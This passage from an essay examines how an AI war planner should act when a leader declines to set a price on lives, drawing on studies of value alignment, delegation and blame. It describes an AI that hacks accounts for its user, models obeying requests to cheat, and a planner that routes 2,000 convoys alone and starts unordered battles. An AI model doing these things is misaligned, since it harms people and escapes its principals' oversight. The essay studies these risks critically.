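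The programme started with battlefield triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first. Researchers describe each medic by a few attributes, such as how much weight the medic gives to a patient's moral responsibility for the situation. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) presents triage scenarios in which each answer reflects a high or low level of an attribute. The researchers give a model a target level and check whether it picks the matching answer. In a case from *ALIGN* (2025), an unadjusted model treats an injured thief first because his wounds are more serious, but a medic who cares a great deal about what patients deserve might not.

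Telling a model what to value doesn't always work. In *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), models leaned towards high levels of the attributes and struggled when instructed to aim for low ones. The method worked better when a simple calculation chose the answer closest to the target. The DARPA contractor Kitware describes a similar approach in *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026). Its language model scores the options against the attributes, and a separate statistical step makes the recommendation. A war planner built this way would at least have a target that the leader could inspect.

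In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues studied 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics. They measured four attributes of each participant, including how far the participant favoured patients from their own unit and how far they put their own safety first. They then showed each participant the decisions of an AI system set to resemble that participant, one set to differ, and an unadjusted one.

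Participants trusted an AI more when its decisions resembled their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so this explained roughly 5 percent of the variation in trust. When they had to hand decisions to either the matched AI or the unadjusted one, they chose the matched one 85 percent of the time. They couldn't keep the decisions for themselves, so we don't know how often they would have wanted to. The attribute scores also predicted some of what people did in a more realistic virtual-reality exercise, such as the order they treated patients in.

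British and American scientists ran related trials at two British bases in October 2025. Participants learned only afterwards that the "medic" they were judging was an AI, according to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, an article from Dstl, Britain's defence research laboratory. Dstl gave no results when it described the trials in March 2026, and Langford reported in *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* that the analysis was continuing.

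The programme has since moved to cybersecurity. Kitware says DARPA wants people to delegate 85 percent of decisions to AI, up from 60 percent in the first phase. That is an odd measure of success, because delegation could rise if people stopped checking the systems as well as if the systems improved. DARPA's own description, *In the Moment*, is more careful and presents the effect of alignment on delegation as a question to investigate.

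These results don't transfer easily to a war cabinet. Medics know they have to choose between patients, so they face tragic trade-offs and have accepted the job of making them. A leader who thinks it wrong to weigh lives against gain hasn't accepted that job, and scoring plans for "concern for residents" would mean setting the missing weight under another name. An AI that faithfully copies a person would also copy that person's faults, so a planner aligned to a general who favours his own unit will favour it too. The researchers tested whether the AI matched people but didn't test whether it should.

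The scope of the delegation also matters. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that the case for delegating depends on how well an AI's values match the principal's, how accurate its beliefs are and which actions it can take. Trusting it with every problem would require a near-perfect match in values. A match on four triage attributes might justify letting a system sort the wounded, but it is little evidence about whether the same system should choose between A and B.

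### Whether asking changes the answer

The planner could instead ask the leader, but the conversation may itself affect what the leader cares about. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults advise strangers on real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wanted to stay. Before writing their advice on one dilemma, 150 of them discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers told each model to act as a thinking partner and not to recommend anything or promote any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about the same dilemma. Everyone filled in a questionnaire about their values before the discussion or reading, just after it, and again one task later.

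People who had talked to a model moved towards personal goals, compared with the group that only read. The shift was between 0.31 and 0.43 points on a scale based on ratings from 1 to 6, a small to medium effect. It came mainly from values such as achievement and power, and concern for others hardly fell. All three models moved people in the same direction. By the next task, a few minutes later and without any AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

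A short-lived shift in values could still affect a war, because a leader may approve a plan discussed with an AI planner before the effect wears off. The leader might not notice the shift. Participants' opinions of the model, including how much they trusted it, didn't predict whose values had shifted.

The conversations in the experiment took nearly four minutes longer than reading the text, so the extra thinking time may have mattered more than what the model wrote. None of the dilemmas was the participant's own, and none involved killing anyone. The effect could easily go in a different direction for a head of government, who might think more about victory or more about the 20 residents after discussing B.

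Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring people's values before the conversation, separately from it, or again after a delay. The port staff could similarly give the leader a plain sheet listing A and B and record a choice before the planner joins in. If the leader switches options after talking to the planner, an aide can ask why. A new fact about the enemy's reserves is a good reason to switch. If the leader can't give a reason, the staff should ask again the next morning, if the operation can wait.

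### When no answer comes

Suppose plan A captures the hills above the town, while plan B captures the hills and then the town. If the leader hasn't chosen by the time the attack must begin, the planner can recommend taking the hills first. The leader can still order the attack on the town later, which would add 20 points and 20 deaths. The ten deaths in the hills are permanent, so only part of the plan stays reversible.

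Waiting also usually has a downside. If the enemy uses the delay to reinforce the town, capturing it might take 30 lives instead of 20. A leader with a λ of 0.8 would have ordered the attack at 20 deaths, because the deaths would cancel only 16 of the 20 points the town was worth. At 30 deaths, the same leader would call it off, because the deaths would cancel 24 points. By not stating λ in time, this leader ends up with the result that a leader with a λ above 1 would have wanted from the start.

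For this reason the leader should approve a fallback in advance, such as "if you can't reach me, stop at the hills". The leader can do this without pricing lives. A leader who won't approve any fallback might be avoiding responsibility or might think both plans are wrong. The staff should ask which, because a planner that treats every silence as permission to take the hills would start a battle nobody ordered.

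### The shortlist and the small decisions

A leader can be free to choose and still have little influence over the result, because the shortlist can change the recommendation. With all four plans and a range from 0.1 to 2, minimax regret selects B. If the staff leave out C because they are sure the leader would reject it, A's largest regret falls from 24 to 18 and the rule selects A.

The staff can make the shortlist harder to exploit by fixing the rule for choosing it before they see the plans. They might include every plan that comes out best somewhere in the range of weights, any plan that comes out best when residents count for more than soldiers, and one plan from outside the range in case the range is wrong. The summary should include the number of plans the planner left out, and the leader should be able to ask for them. A second team with no favourite plan could also check the list,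 although a busy headquarters may skip this step.

Small decisions are harder to control. Suppose the planner also chooses routes for 2,000 supply convoys. The faster road saves a few hours per convoy but adds 0.01 expected deaths. The planner must consult the leader about any choice that adds at least one expected death, so it never asks and always takes the faster road. Together, these choices add 20 expected deaths, the same as the difference between A and B that the leader agonised over.

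Asking 2,000 separate questions would be absurd, so the staff can combine them into one by asking whether convoys should use the fast road throughout the campaign, with the loss of about 20 lives. The planner can also keep a running total of expected deaths from choices it made alone and return to the leader after every five. The danger is that staff will come to treat the five deaths as an allowance they are free to use up.

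Somebody probably has to state a weight for choices that the staff can't combine, such as where each medical helicopter waits. The weight could apply only to those choices and expire after a month. A leader who hates pricing lives may accept a temporary rule for helicopters more readily than a general one.

### Who gets the blame

Leaving the weight open also makes it harder to say who decided. Some leaders might like a machine for this reason. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on people who could profit from a machine's dishonesty. In the basic task, participants rolled a die in private and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying.

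When participants reported the die rolls themselves, 95 percent were honest. About 75 percent were honest when they had to give a machine an explicit rule for each number, but only about 15 percent were when they instead turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The dial let people get a machine to lie without telling it to. Similarly, a leader who tells an AI planner to "win quickly" could get a plan with more deaths without having accepted them.

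Vague instructions don't always have this effect. When participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, only about a quarter said they had asked for cheating, and they didn't ask for significantly more from machines than from people. But machines mostly obeyed requests to cheat on every roll, while about half of the human agents refused, even though complying would have earned them more. GPT-4 and the other models tested are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Still, a human staff officer who refuses a shameful order forces the leader to repeat or withdraw it, and a compliant planner removes that check.

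Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people behaved about as generously when a partner had chosen to delegate to a language model as when the model had taken over at random. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found more cooperation with delegation in a game where a whole group shares a risk. It also mentions an older experiment in which people tended to choose human agents who would give away the least money, so leaders can delegate ruthless decisions to other people as well as to software.

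The public may reward vagueness as well. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told British and American participants about a man-made disaster in banking, in which an AI system hacked people's accounts to make money for its user. Participants rated how much each party was to blame, from 0 to 100:

| What the user did | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
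|---|---|---|
| Told the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| Told the AI to make money | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Gave neither the goal nor the method | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The user escaped much blame by leaving the method to the AI, and having set the goal made almost no difference. If voters judge leaders in the same way, a leader who orders the planner to take the town and says nothing about deaths is better protected from blame than one who approves B and its 30 deaths.

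But voters may be less forgiving than this. The user in the story had an innocent aim and no reason to expect a crime, while a leader who orders an attack knows that people will die. When the story included the AI's developer, participants also gave the developer a large causal role, which reduced the role they gave the user. A government that bought its planner from a software company could try to share the blame with the company, but a ministry that had built its own would find this harder.

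Someone lower down may suffer instead. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people's tendency to place too much responsibility on the human operator nearest to a machine. In the north, that might be a colonel who had 30 seconds to approve the top plan on a screen. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, connects this idea to its own question of where fault goes when jurors can no longer assign any to the AI. It also cites research in which people expected both developers and users to pay for harm caused by machines, with developers paying more. So the person the public blames for the deaths may not be the one who pays for the harm.

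### What to write down

A full record would protect the colonel. It would contain the plans the planner considered, the range of weights and who chose it, the questions the leader received, the answers, and any default the planner used when no answer came. An inquiry could then see that the colonel had 30 seconds and that the leader had ignored two requests to choose. The staff could also use the record to find patterns that nobody intended, such as the 20 deaths on the supply roads.

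Leaders have reasons to dislike such a record. Jurors have punished carmakers over similar documents, and an enemy who stole the record could learn which losses would stop an attack. A leader who expects every question to appear in a newspaper may refuse to answer any of them. Staff may also write with a future inquiry in mind and leave out their real doubts.

Governments could seal the record for some years while letting a small oversight committee read it immediately. This would keep it from the enemy and most newspapers, but it wouldn't satisfy a leader who wants to be able to deny everything, and it shouldn't. Secrecy about λ can have a military purpose, but it's hard to think of one that requires keeping the oversight committee from knowing who approved an attack.

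The record can state that the leader saw A and B and chose B, and list the deaths in each group under each option, without including a price. A historian could still infer something about λ from that.

### Demand a rate, plan without one or decline

Some people would require a rate before the planner does anything. They have a good case when choices are small and numerous, because without a rate the programmers' habits will determine how convoys and helicopters are used. Their case is weaker for a single large operation, because a leader under pressure may invent a number, which the planner would then apply with great precision.

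Planning without a rate works best when there are a few large choices and the leader has time to look at them. It still involves value judgments, since somebody chooses the groups, the range, the shortlist and the fallback. But a leader can see and change each of these more easily than a weight inside a formula. In the north, the planner needs at most two answers. If B wins throughout a range the leader has accepted, the planner can recommend B and explain that no answer inside the range would change its advice.

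The planner could also describe the plans without recommending any. This is the most respectful option when a leader has refused the comparison on principle, and the right one when the ranking depends on the weight the leader has not given and the leader has approved no fallback. But with 300 plans, the planner must list them in some order, which in effect recommends the ones at the top.

A planner could use all of these methods in one campaign. It could use a temporary weight for the helicopters, ask the leader two questions about the town, and make no recommendation if the leader rejects both. The leader should know each time which method the planner is using. A plain statement at the top of the summary would be enough, for example that A and B differ by 20 points, five soldiers and 15 residents, and that the planner has no basis for choosing between them.
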